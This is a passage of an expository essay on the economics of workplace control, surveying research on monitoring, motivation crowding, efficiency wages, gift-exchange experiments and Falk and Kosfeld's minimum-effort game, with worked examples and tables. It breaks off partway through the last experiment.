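# Hidden Costs of Control: How Monitoring, Distrust and Fair Treatment Affect Effort

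## Effort that a contract cannot specify

The hidden costs of control are the losses an employer suffers when workers respond to supervision, required minimums or penalties by choosing to give less effort. Economists mostly assumed that closer control would raise effort, or at worst not change it. From the early 1970s on, psychologists collected evidence that outside pressure and reward can weaken a person's own wish to do a task. Since the 1990s, experimenters have tested these two views against each other by letting one person (the employer, or "principal") set the terms of a job and another (the worker, or "agent") choose how hard to work. Nearly all the workers in these studies were free to leave, which matters when applying the results to people or systems that are not.

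### Why labor contracts have gaps

An employer can specify when a shift starts and how many parcels a worker must pack, and can check both. Care, initiative and honesty are much harder to specify or check. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, point out that labor contracts often fix a wage, attach no explicit reward to performance and leave the worker considerable discretion. Beyond attendance, the employer wants what the economist Oliver Williamson called "consummate cooperation", in which the worker fills gaps in the instructions, takes initiative and uses judgment. A machinist who admits to a bad weld before anyone inspects it helps the firm in a way that no contract clause could have described, and no court could rule on whether he had cooperated enough in this way over the year. Effort of this kind, above what the employer can enforce, is called discretionary effort.

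Economists disagree about why there are gaps in contracts, and Kessler and Leider (2013) review the explanations in *Finding the Cost of Control*. The older ones are that detailed clauses are expensive to write and enforce, and that people cannot foresee everything. A later explanation is that when a job has several tasks, an incentive tied to the measurable task may draw effort away from the others. Other theorists have suggested that employers leave contracts loose on purpose, because a contract that covers everything may lead the worker to infer that the employer has something to hide or that other workers behave badly. If control does reduce workers' goodwill, employers leave some gaps deliberately to preserve it.

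Employment also gives the employer a partial substitute for detailed clauses. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, models it as an ongoing relationship in which the employer gains authority to choose the worker's actions instead of bargaining over each one. This authority lets the employer decide what the worker does next, but gives much less control over how well the worker does it.

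### The selfish-worker prediction

Standard theory assumes that workers like money and dislike effort. Fehr and Gächter describe a laboratory game, which they ran with Georg Kirchsteiger in 1997, that expresses these preferences as payoffs. The employer offers a wage *w* and asks for a certain effort. The worker then chooses an actual effort *e* between 1 and 10. The employer earns 10*e* − *w* and the worker earns *w* − *c*(*e*), where the cost *c*(*e*) is zero at *e* = 1 and rises with effort. The employer must pay the wage whatever the worker does, so each step above 1 only reduces the worker's earnings. A selfish worker therefore chooses 1, and an employer who expects this has no reason to offer a generous wage.

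Suppose the employer could enforce a minimum effort of 3. The selfish worker would move up to 3 and the employer would gain 20. On this theory, a worker already giving 5 would continue to give 5. Monitoring backed by penalties works in much the same way, since it makes shirking less attractive. The theory therefore predicts that, apart from the cost of supervisors, control can never hurt the employer.

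Many firms act as though control raises effort. Kessler and Leider cite figures showing that the number of supervisors per employee rose in many developed countries between 1960 and 1995. This is weak evidence that control works, since firms can be wrong and jobs changed a great deal over those years. But anyone who thinks control backfires has to explain why employers keep using it.

### Frey's two effects

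In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, the Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1993) accepted the standard theory that monitoring has a disciplining effect, but argued that it can also reduce effort. Many workers have what he called a psychological contract with their employer, an unwritten understanding that includes some trust. These workers take tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and cut their effort. Frey expected this crowding-out effect to dominate where employer and worker have a personal relationship, and the disciplining effect where the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market.

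Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, give the argument a formal version. The worker chooses the performance *P* at which the benefit of doing slightly more, *B*, just equals the extra cost, *C*. Both depend on *E*, the strength of the employer's intervention. Differentiating that condition gives the worker's response:

d*P*\*/d*E* = (*B*<sub>PE</sub> − *C*<sub>PE</sub>) / (*C*<sub>PP</sub> − *B*<sub>PP</sub>)

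The denominator is positive, because extra effort gets steadily more costly and brings steadily less benefit, so the sign depends on the numerator. *C*<sub>PE</sub> is the change that control makes to the marginal cost of performing. Control makes performing cheap relative to shirking, so this term is negative, and subtracting it pushes effort up: the disciplining effect. *B*<sub>PE</sub> is the change in what the worker gets out of performing well. It is negative when control crowds out motivation and positive when the worker takes the intervention as support, which Frey and Jegen call crowding in. Standard theory is the special case in which *B*<sub>PE</sub> is zero. In words:

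net change in effort = disciplining effect + crowding effect

A small invented example shows how a minimum effort requirement can either raise or lower average effort. Without a minimum, selfish workers give 0 and motivated workers give 6. If the employer imposes a minimum of 2, selfish workers rise to 2, while motivated workers take offense and drop to 3. If *s* is the share of motivated workers, average effort changes by 2(1 − *s*) − 3*s*, or 2 − 5*s*. The employer gains when fewer than 40 percent of the workers are motivated and loses when more are. A minimum of 4 gives a different result, because the offended workers can fall no lower than 4.

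| Share of motivated workers | Average effort, left free | Average effort, minimum of 2 | Average effort, minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

With 60 percent of workers motivated, the employer loses from the weak minimum but gains from the strong one. Even in the top row, where the employer gains, each motivated worker withdraws 3 units of effort, which is the hidden cost of control. Kessler and Leider distinguish this cost from a fall in total effort. The distinction matters because an experiment can find the hidden cost without finding that total effort falls.

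The equation alone could not be refuted by any experiment, because it is consistent with both a rise and a fall in effort. The testable part of Frey's claim is that personal relationships determine which of the two occurs.

### Two sources of goodwill

The "motivated" workers in the example could be driven by intrinsic motivation or by reciprocity. Frey and Jegen take their definition of intrinsic motivation from the psychologist Edward Deci, whose experiments on rewards started much of this research. People are intrinsically motivated, by this definition, when they receive no apparent reward except the activity itself. Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kind treatment with kindness and unkind treatment with harm, at some sacrifice to oneself. Fehr and Gächter distinguish it from altruism, which is kindness that does not depend on how the other person behaved, and from good behavior motivated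 by an expected later benefit. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* explains that people judge how kind an action is by the intention behind it as well as its consequences.

Intrinsically motivated workers make an effort because they value the task, while reciprocal workers respond to how their employer treats them. A carpenter who loves joinery may do fine work for a mean employer, and a clerk bored by filing may file carefully for a generous one. Control can therefore do harm by making the work feel less like one's own or by showing workers that the employer expects the worst of them. Frey and Jegen note that a dull task leaves no intrinsic motivation to crowd out, but a reciprocal worker can resent being watched at a dull task as much as at any other. Workers who lose interest in a job merely stop trying, but those who feel badly treated may also harm their employer. Fehr and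 Gächter cite a rise in theft by employees whose firms had cut their wages.

In the one-shot experiments that Fehr and Gächter collect, between 40 and 66 percent of subjects made reciprocal choices and between 20 and 30 percent behaved entirely selfishly. With those shares, the weak minimum in the example above would at best break even, but the example's other numbers are made up, and experiments have to measure the real size of each response. Researchers also disagree about what drives the reciprocal choices. Some point to a dislike of unequal outcomes, others to a wish to repay good or bad intentions, and a few to mistakes by people who are not used to one-shot games.

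These two motives do not cover the whole subject. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, complained that economists who explained organizations by opportunism and hidden information left out authority, coordination and identification (a worker's sense that the organization's aims are also their own). The experiments provide much less evidence about identification, because an hour in a laboratory can hardly produce it.

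### How experiments measure effort

In many experiments effort is only a number, called stated effort, which the worker picks from a table and pays the listed cost for, as in the 1997 wage game. The experimenter therefore knows the cost of every choice and can work out exactly what a selfish worker would do. Stated effort can measure reciprocity, but it can hardly measure interest in the work, because there is no task to enjoy. Some researchers therefore give their subjects a real task.

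Dickinson and Villeval (2004) tested Frey's claim directly in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* Workers had to advance along a curve, and the height they reached was their output. Slow steps were free, but fast ones cost money. The employer chose the probability of a check. A worker earned 100 points if nobody checked or if output reached 75. If a check found output between 40 and 75, the worker earned 60 points, and if it found less, 20. Reaching 75 cost about 20 points on average, while stopping at 40 meant losing 40 points if checked, so a selfish worker would aim for 75 only if the chance of a check was at least one half. Some employers and workers were strangers who changed partners. Others stayed together, introduced themselves beforehand and knew they could discuss each other's decisions afterward.

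Most workers responded to the disciplining effect, among partners as well as strangers. Yet a fair number reached the target when the employer had chosen no checks, which a selfish worker would not do. Dickinson and Villeval also found some crowding out when checks went beyond the level needed to deter a selfish worker, the pair knew each other, and the employer's income rose with output. So Frey was right that personal contact matters, but contact alone did not make crowding out stronger than the disciplining effect. Dickinson and Villeval describe what was lost as intrinsic motivation, but the pattern looks at least as much like reciprocity, because pleasure in a task should not depend on who profits from it.

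Repeated play is closer to a real job, but a worker who tries hard may be protecting a reputation or avoiding an uncomfortable conversation. Anonymous one-shot games remove those motives, but they also remove most features of a real workplace. Small stakes are another common worry about laboratory experiments, though a less serious one than it sounds, because Fehr and Gächter report strong reciprocity in a Moscow experiment whose subjects earned, on average, ten weeks' income in two hours. Field studies have real jobs and real stakes but less precise measures. One survey of managers that Dickinson and Villeval discuss measured effort by hours worked and monitoring by how regular and formal the evaluations were.

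Experimenters also have to decide when to ask workers for their choices. Under direct response, the worker learns what the employer did and then acts. Under the strategy method, workers say in advance what they would do in each case, such as how much effort they would give with and without an imposed minimum, and the answer for the case that occurs determines the pay. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a more elaborate version of this method in 1967. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, illustrate its advantage with a game in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision to their partners. The strategy method yielded 66 answers, where direct response would have yielded 5. In research on control, it also lets researchers compare each worker's two answers to see who gives less when controlled and by how much.

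However, people may not act in the moment as they say they would. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the strategy method, in which subjects decide in advance how they would respond to a move, with direct response, in which they react to a move they actually face. Of these, 16 showed no difference, 9 were mixed and 4 showed a difference. Subjects punished less under the strategy method. In one game, 42 percent punished a selfish move when they faced it, but none did when deciding in advance. Still, every treatment effect that appeared under the strategy method also appeared under direct response.

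Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, are less reassuring. They argue that the two methods are equivalent if people care only about money, but that thinking about one case can change how a person feels about another. They tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Acceptance was about 18 percentage points higher under direct response. People therefore punished more under the strategy method, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier survey, so researchers cannot apply a simple correction. A much larger online experiment with over 8,000 participants, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), found no sign that the strategy method changed people's willingness to reward cooperation or reject unfair offers, though the method did reduce choices that looked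 like mistakes. On balance, the direction of an effect found with the strategy method deserves more confidence than its size, and a direct-response check is worth having. Kessler and Leider report that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's 2006 experiment, the best-known finding that a required minimum can lower effort, passed such a check.

### Freedom to leave

In the usual wage game, the worker can reject the offer. Dickinson and Villeval removed that option, so workers with a grievance could express it only through effort. Some crowding out still occurred, so it does not depend on being able to refuse a particular contract. But people taking part in a laboratory session for pay are far from captive, and the wages were high enough that no worker had reason to regret the deal.

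Outside the laboratory, almost all of these mechanisms depend in some way on a free worker's outside option, meaning what he or she gets by refusing or leaving the job. The threat of dismissal disciplines only people who would be worse off elsewhere. Good pay looks generous when the employer could have paid less, and it is not clear what would seem generous to someone who had no say in taking the job. Distrust may hurt only people who expected to be trusted. Interest in the work itself seems to depend least on the right to quit, though an order that nobody can refuse may be the kind of pressure that destroys it. Knowing which of these mechanisms require a worker who is free to leave would show how much of the evidence carries over to unfree labor, the work of people who cannot lawfully or safely refuse or quit, and to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools and that developers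 train instead of hiring.

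## Whether higher pay and fair treatment raise effort

Employers who pay more than the market rate may get more effort, and economists have two main explanations. Workers may try harder because they do not want to lose an unusually good job, or because they feel that good pay deserves good work. In either case, economists call the wage an efficiency wage if the extra output covers its cost. The first explanation requires that the employer can dismiss people, but a sense of fairness might in principle raise effort even where nobody can quit or be fired.

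### The no-shirking condition

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, wanted to explain why wages do not fall until everyone who wants a job has one. Suppose jobs are plentiful and every firm pays the same. A worker dismissed for shirking can start an identical job the next morning, so dismissal is no punishment. One firm can make it a punishment by paying more than its rivals. If all firms raise pay, none pays more than the others, but labor becomes more expensive and firms hire fewer people. Dismissal is then a punishment again, because the resulting unemployment makes it harder for a dismissed worker to find another job.

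In the model, a worker either works, at a personal cost *e*, or shirks at no cost. Employed people receive a wage *w* and unemployed people a benefit *z*. Four yearly rates complete the description:

- *b*, at which workers leave their jobs for reasons unrelated to effort
- *q*, at which employers catch shirkers, whom they then dismiss
- *a*, at which unemployed people find jobs
- *r*, at which workers discount the future

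Write *V*<sub>N</sub> for the lifetime value of having a job and working, *V*<sub>S</sub> for having a job and shirking, and *V*<sub>U</sub> for being unemployed. Each value, multiplied by the discount rate, equals current income plus the expected gain or loss from moving into or out of work:

*rV*<sub>N</sub> = *w* − *e* + *b*(*V*<sub>U</sub> − *V*<sub>N</sub>)

*rV*<sub>S</sub> = *w* + (*b* + *q*)(*V*<sub>U</sub> − *V*<sub>S</sub>)

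*rV*<sub>U</sub> = *z* + *a*(*V*<sub>N</sub> − *V*<sub>U</sub>)

Subtracting the shirker's equation from the working employee's gives

(*r* + *b*)(*V*<sub>N</sub> − *V*<sub>S</sub>) = *q*(*V*<sub>S</sub> − *V*<sub>U</sub>) − *e*

Working is therefore at least as good as shirking when *q*(*V*<sub>S</sub> − *V*<sub>U</sub>) ≥ *e*. The rate at which employers catch shirkers, multiplied by how much more a shirker values the job than unemployment, must be at least as large as the cost of effort.

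To turn this into a wage, subtract the unemployed person's equation from the working employee's, which gives *V*<sub>N</sub> − *V*<sub>U</sub> = (*w* − *e* − *z*)/(*r* + *a* + *b*). At the lowest wage that deters shirking, *V*<sub>N</sub> and *V*<sub>S</sub> are equal, so this expression can replace *V*<sub>S</sub> − *V*<sub>U</sub> in the condition. When unemployment is steady, as many people lose jobs as find them, and *a* + *b* equals *b*/*u*, where *u* is the unemployment rate. The result is the no-shirking condition:

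*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*b*/*u* + *r*)

In an invented example, the benefit is worth $10 an hour, and a worker would need another $5 an hour to make up for the effort. One worker in five leaves each year for unrelated reasons (*b* = 0.2), and the discount rate is 5 percent. If employers could see effort perfectly, $15 an hour would be enough to prevent shirking. The table gives the lowest hourly wage that prevents it when they can't see effort perfectly.

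| Unemployment rate | Shirkers caught once a year on average | Twice a year | Four times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $35.25 | $25.13 | $20.06 |
| 10% | $25.25 | $20.13 | $17.56 |
| 20% | $20.25 | $17.63 | $16.31 |

As unemployment approaches zero, *b*/*u* grows without limit and no wage is high enough. More generous unemployment benefits also raise the required wage, because workers lose less when they are dismissed.

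The table also shows that high pay can only partly replace monitoring in this model. At 10 percent unemployment, an employer who catches shirkers twice as fast can pay about $5 an hour less. But an employer who never checks gets no extra effort however much he pays, because higher pay works by giving workers more to lose if they are fired. Paying workers well and trusting them therefore needs some other justification.

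Shapiro and Stiglitz considered whether employers could punish shirking more cheaply. Workers might, for example, post a bond that they forfeit if they are caught shirking. But many workers have too little money for a bond, and the employer would be tempted to accuse honest workers and keep theirs. Raising pay with seniority creates a similar temptation, since the employer gains by dismissing people just before their raises. The model leaves out the bad reputation that a dismissed worker may carry to the next employer, search costs, and the loss of skills useful only in the old job, all of which make dismissal a penalty even when jobs are easy to find.

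Data from real firms give the model some support. A 1991 study by Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin, which Autor (2003) lists among the early tests of the theory, compared plants within one company. Plants that paid further above local wages dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. Fear of losing a good job could explain this, but higher pay may also attract more careful applicants, and grateful workers would also break fewer rules.

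### Pay as a gift

The fairness explanation goes back to Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*. Akerlof argued that effort depends on a group's norms about what makes a fair day's work, and that a firm may pay above the market-clearing wage to influence those norms. One of his examples was the sociologist George Homans's study of young women who recorded customers' payments at a utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour, and the women averaged 353, although they earned nothing extra. Akerlof described the extra entries as the workers' gift to the firm, and pay above the necessary level as the firm's gift to them.

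Akerlof and Janet Yellen gave the idea a simple form in *The Fair Wage-Effort Hypothesis and Unemployment* (1990). If *w*\* is the wage that the worker considers fair, and normal effort is 1, then

*e* = min(*w*/*w*\*, 1)

A worker who receives 80 percent of the fair wage gives 80 percent of normal effort, but one who receives 120 percent gives only normal effort. This version is already asymmetric, because underpaying workers reduces output while paying them more than they think is fair does not raise it.

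Neither the chance of being caught nor the value of unemployment appears in this equation, so a worker could respond to fair pay even on the last day of a job or in a job they could not lose. The no-shirking condition fails as soon as *V*<sub>U</sub> is as high as the value of the job. Someone forced to work under bad conditions might even welcome dismissal, and an employer would then need some other punishment. Fairness still depends partly on the outside option, because people usually judge a fair wage by what they earned before, what their colleagues earn and what similar work pays elsewhere. It is hard to say what *w*\* would be for somebody with none of these comparisons.

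In an ordinary firm, both explanations predict that better-paid workers try harder. To tell the explanations apart, researchers needed jobs in which the worker had nothing to gain from pleasing the employer, and these were easiest to create in the laboratory.

### Gift exchange in the laboratory

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, put employers and workers into a market with more workers than jobs. Employers called out wage offers, and any worker could accept one. After accepting, the worker chose an effort level of at least 0.1. The instructions spoke of buyers, sellers and quality, but the structure was that of a labor market. Andreoni, in *Trust Games Part 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives the payoffs:

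- worker: *w* − *c*(*e*) − 26
- employer: (126 − *w*)*e*

The cost *c*(*e*) rises ever more steeply with effort, and the 26 is a fixed cost of taking the job. A selfish worker accepts any wage above 26 and gives the minimum effort. Wages came in steps of 5, so employers should offer 30. Employers had no need to offer more, because unemployed workers were competing for every job.

Employers offered wages far above 30, expected better effort in return, and on average got it. Wages were still well above the level predicted for selfish people after twelve rounds of trading, so inexperience cannot fully explain them. But high offers alone do not prove that employers were counting on reciprocity. Employers might have been generous themselves, or afraid that workers would reject a low offer out of spite.

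In a follow-up experiment, *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998) had the same people trade under two sets of rules. When workers could choose their effort, employers paid more than twice the lowest wage a selfish worker would accept. When the experimenters fixed effort in advance, the same employers pushed wages down toward that lowest level. Generosity and fear that workers would reject low offers should have kept wages up in both cases, so most of the difference must have come from employers expecting workers to put in more effort in return for a good wage.

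In the 1993 experiment, however, employers risked unusually little by paying high wages. An employer who paid 30 and got the minimum effort earned (126 − 30) × 0.1, or 9.6. Paying 70 for the same effort still earned 5.6, only 4 points less, and an effort of 0.2 was enough to make the higher wage more profitable. Andreoni points out that an ordinary firm's profit would be 126*e* − *w*. A raise from 30 to 70 would then cost the full 40 points, and effort would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.42 to repay it. The 1997 wage game described earlier avoids this problem because employers paid the wage whatever the effort, and many of its workers also reciprocated.

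Engelmann and Ortmann (2002), in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, objected more generally that in most of these games the selfish choice is the lowest effort available, so a confused or careless worker can err only upward, and the error looks like kindness. In the 1993 game, a little extra effort could also be worth up to twelve times what it cost the worker. They ran 13 sessions in Berlin and Zurich, most of them with payoffs under which a selfish worker would choose an effort in the middle of the range, so that mistakes could fall on either side. Many workers chose effort at or near the selfish level. The sessions provided little sign that workers rewarded good wages, but substantial evidence that they punished poor ones.

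Andreoni also reports an experiment by Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and John Kagel in which workers and employers saw a table of what each combination of wage and effort would earn them both. Workers who saw the table put in so much less effort in return for high wages that those wages were no longer profitable. Some of the apparent reciprocity in earlier games may therefore have come from people who had not worked out the consequences of their choices. The 1998 comparison is still hard to explain without reciprocity, but the strength of reciprocity depends on the payoffs and on how easily people can see them.

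### Raises and gifts in short real jobs

Field experiments keep the one-time job but replace the effort table with actual work. In the best-known early study, *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) recruited students to enter data for a university library at $12 an hour. Some learned on arrival that they would receive $20 instead. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2021) puts the initial rise in effort at 20 to 25 percent. The difference disappeared after the first few hours. The effect also faded in door-to-door fundraising, where Gneezy and List raised some workers' pay from $10 to $20 an hour. The firm would have done better to hire more people at the original wage.

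With only 19 workers in the library experiment and 23 in the fundraising experiment, a few unusually fast or slow people could have produced much of the pattern. If the fading was real, the workers may have lost their initial enthusiasm, or they may have got used to $20 an hour and stopped seeing it as a gift. In a permanent job, either process would leave the employer paying the higher wage indefinitely for a brief improvement. Constança Esteves-Sorenson (2018) later repeated the data-entry design with 162 workers and raises of 50 to 100 percent, removed several possible distortions, and found little support for gift exchange.

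The form of a gift may matter more than its size. In *The currency of reciprocity*, Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe (2012) hired people to catalog library books for €36. Some received a surprise €7 in cash, and others a gift-wrapped thermos flask of similar value. The thermos raised output by about 25 percent, while plain cash raised it much less. Workers who could choose between the two mostly preferred the money, which rules out the explanation that the thermos worked because they valued it more. Cash also raised output when the employer had taken trouble over its presentation. The workers seem to have responded to the thought behind the gift, as intention-based theories of reciprocity predict.

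Duncan Gilchrist, Michael Luca and Deepak Malhotra (2016) found something similar when they hired online workers to type in distorted text. Workers who accepted $3 an hour and then got an unexpected extra dollar were about 20 percent more productive. Workers offered $4 from the start did no better than those on $3. An employer who advertises high wages may therefore get no extra effort in return, since workers regard the wage as the agreed price. This makes it harder for Akerlof's theory to explain permanently high wages, because workers come to expect them.

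Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette studied which workers respond to higher pay. In their experiment, first described in the working paper *Fairness and Effort* and published in 2015, a Swiss publishing house hired people for a short job distributing newspapers and raised some workers' pay from 22 to 27 francs an hour. Output rose by about 4 percent on average. Ten weeks later, the researchers asked the workers what they had thought of the original wage. Those who had felt underpaid had worked much harder after the raise, while those who had felt fairly paid had not changed their effort. Even among those who had felt underpaid, only the people who reciprocated in a separate laboratory game had responded to the raise by working harder.

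This is close to what Akerlof and Yellen's formula predicts, which is that a raise increases effort only when workers were being paid less than they considered fair. The workers judged the wage afterwards, so some may have adjusted their view to fit how hard they remembered working. Still, the result helps to explain why other experiments disagree. Most of them offered a good wage for a simple job, and if nearly everybody already thought that wage fair, there was little unfairness for a raise to correct.

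### What a gift is worth to the employer

If workers produce no more after a gift, they may have felt no goodwill, or they may have felt it but been unable to work much faster. DellaVigna and colleagues designed three experiments to separate these two explanations by measuring how workers responded to ordinary pay as well as to gifts.

In their largest office experiment, 446 temporary workers stuffed envelopes for several charities in ten 20-minute batches. Before the last two batches, a charity that had earlier paid $7 a batch either paid $7 again, doubled the pay to $14, cut it to $3, or paid $7 and added a gift-wrapped $14 thermos. Neither the pay changes nor the thermos had a detectable effect. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 5.6 percent from the extra cash and of more than 2 percent from the thermos.

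But money had little effect either. Going from no piece rate to 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12 percent. The workers were evidently already near the fastest pace they could sustain, and DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent increase in motivation raised output by about 0.1 percent. By that estimate, a gift would have to multiply a worker's goodwill more than fivefold to raise output by 20 percent. Counting envelopes is therefore a poor way to detect modest gratitude, and the large effects in small early studies look even more surprising.

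The next experiment measured a more responsive outcome, the amount of extra time people chose to work. It paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data coding and then asked whether they would stay for up to another hour. Some were told the extra time was unpaid, some were offered 25 or 50 cents a minute, and some got a $15 gift but no pay for staying. The cost column shows what the employer spent for each additional minute of work, compared with the group that got neither pay nor a gift.

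| Offer | Average extra minutes | Cost per minute gained |
|---|---|---|
| No pay, no gift | 2.5 | – |
| 25 cents a minute | 15.6 | $0.30 |
| 50 cents a minute | 29.9 | $0.55 |
| $15 in cash afterward | 8.1 | $2.68 |
| $15 thermos afterward | 6.7 | $3.57 |
| $15 thermos before starting | 9.1 | $2.27 |

Gifts did lead people to do unpaid work, and the effect did not fade quickly: a thermos received two hours earlier was at least as effective as one just received. But the extra work was worth less to the employer than the gifts cost. DellaVigna and colleagues assumed that a minute of work was worth 50 cents to the employer, which makes the response to $15 in cash worth about $2.80. In a third experiment, with 2,000 online workers, a 40-cent gift led people to check 1.9 more addresses, each worth 5 or 10 cents to the employer.

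The same experiments suggest that much unpaid effort has little to do with gifts. Workers stuffed about 10 percent more envelopes when the charity would use them than in training rounds, when they knew the envelopes would be thrown away. Yet doubling the amount each envelope raised for the charity increased output by less than 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Workers cared whether their work was useful, but hardly cared how much the employer gained from it. An employer might therefore lose more by making work seem pointless than by withholding a bonus.

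### Whether unfairness matters more than generosity

Kube, Maréchal and Puppe compared a pay cut with a raise in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013). They advertised library work at €15 an hour. When the 68 workers arrived, some learned that they would get €10 and others that they would get €20. The cut lowered output by more than 20 percent throughout the job, while the raise did not increase it. Firms may therefore have good reason for their reluctance to cut wages, even in a recession.

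However, DellaVigna and colleagues show that output can fall more after unfair treatment than it rises after kind treatment even if people feel both equally strongly, because each increase in effort is harder than the last. In one version of their model, output depends on the logarithm of the worker's goodwill. Raising output by a certain amount might then require goodwill to double, while lowering it by the same amount requires goodwill only to halve, which is a smaller change. The explanation may not matter to employers, who care about output, but it matters to anyone who takes the asymmetry as a fact about human feelings.

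A pay cut doesn't always lower effort either. In the envelope experiment, reducing pay from $7 to $3 a batch made no visible difference, and the results rule out a fall of more than 4.4 percent. This may be partly because the workers were near a comfortable fixed pace. They had also seen their pay change from batch to batch all day, and their schedules listed the last two batches as still to be determined. Kube's workers, by contrast, had come expecting €15 an hour. Low pay probably reduces effort most when workers thought they had been promised more.

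Counting output can also miss part of how workers respond to their treatment. *For love or money?*, a field experiment with temporary workers, measured both the quantity and quality of their work. After a positive gift, quantity rose but quality fell, as if the workers were repaying the employer in the most visible way. After a negative gift, both fell. An employer who counted only finished units would therefore overestimate the benefit of generosity and underestimate the damage from unfairness.

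The best-known natural experiment on unfair treatment concerns hidden defects in tires from the Bridgestone/Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, which Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas studied in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004). In 1994 the company demanded concessions on pay and hours, the workers went on strike, and the company brought in replacements. Many of the strikers later returned without a new contract. In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tires, some of them made at Decatur, after fatal accidents in which the tread came off. Krueger and Mas used several independent sets of records on failed tires to compare Decatur with other plants that made similar tires. Defects were especially common in tires made at Decatur around the time of the company's demands, and again when returning strikers and replacements worked side by side in late 1995 and early 1996.

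The timing is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that untrained replacements made bad tires. The first peak came before the regular workers went on strike, and the later one came after many of them had returned. But this was one plant and one dispute, and several things changed at once. The company introduced longer shifts, which may have tired workers, and people who had been on opposite sides of the strike may have cooperated badly without meaning to harm the company. The records cannot show whether anyone deliberately took less care.

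*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) compares many pay disputes between police unions and towns in New Jersey. When the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator had to choose either the union's final offer or the town's. In the months after a ruling, police who had won solved about 12 percent more crimes per resident than police who had lost. Reported crime was higher after losses. Performance also fell further when the award was further below what the union had asked for, which suggests that officers judged their pay partly against the amount they had hoped for.

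Arbitrators do not choose at random, and a town in financial trouble may be more likely both to win and to have rising crime. The before-and-after comparison reduces this problem but does not remove it. DellaVigna and colleagues cite Mas's result as evidence of negative reciprocity, but officers might instead have been discouraged, or have slowed down deliberately to warn the town before the next negotiation. Even a selfish officer might join such a warning, which depends on a union and a continuing relationship. Since every case had a winner and a loser, the gap between wins and losses does not by itself show how much came from disappointment and how much from satisfaction.

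Unfair treatment probably lowers effort more reliably than generosity raises it, but the evidence is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. The clearest randomized comparison had 68 workers, and the larger envelope experiment found no effect in either direction. Research on bonuses that employers describe as money workers will lose by failing, rather than gain by succeeding, also gives reason for caution. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) pooled studies of these bonuses and found an average effect on productivity of 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.02 in the field, along with signs that journals had favored positive results. These studies did not test wage cuts, which take away real money, but they show that people's dislike of losses can have a large effect in a laboratory and almost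 none at work.

The difference between unfairness and generosity may also be smaller than it looks, because the raises that increased effort most in Cohn, Fehr and Goette's study went to people who already felt underpaid, and so corrected pay they saw as unfair. Employers have better grounds for bringing low wages up to what workers consider fair than for giving more to people who are already content.

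## The experiment in which employers could impose a minimum

The wage experiments varied pay and let workers choose their own effort. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld instead varied how much freedom workers had. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an employer could either leave a worker free or require a small minimum, and many workers gave less when the employer set a minimum. Other researchers who repeated the experiment in Germany, Italy and the United States found the same reaction in many workers, but seldom a clear loss for the average employer.

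### How the game worked

The study had 804 subjects. In the main version, each worker began with 120 points, which were worth real money, and each employer began with none. The worker chose a number of points, *x*, to give up, and the employer received twice that number. They ended with:

- worker: 120 − *x*
- employer: 2*x*

The transfer *x* stands for effort, because the worker gives up *x* points and the employer receives twice as many. A worker who transfers nothing keeps all 120 points and leaves the employer with none. A transfer of 10 leaves the worker with 110 and the employer with 20, and a transfer of 40 leaves them with 80 each.

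Before the worker chose how much to transfer, the employer decided whether to require a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld had set the minimum at 5 points for some pairs, 10 for others and 20 for the rest, so the employer could not choose its size. Imposing it cost the employer nothing. Each pair played once, and workers answered by the strategy method, stating how much they would transfer if the minimum was imposed and how much if it was not.

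A selfish worker would transfer 0 when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control could only help the employer. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) point out in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* that employers also have no reason to avoid imposing a minimum on workers who care about a fair division. Someone who thinks 40 points is fair can still transfer 40 under a minimum of 10, so the division stays the same. A worker who transfers 40 when free and only 15 when controlled must therefore be reacting to the employer's decision itself. Control also placed little material burden on workers, since even the highest minimum took only a sixth of their points.

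### What workers and employers chose

The table gives the average transfers, along with what they were worth to the employer.

| Minimum | Average transfer, free | Average transfer, controlled | Employer's earnings, free | Employer's earnings, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

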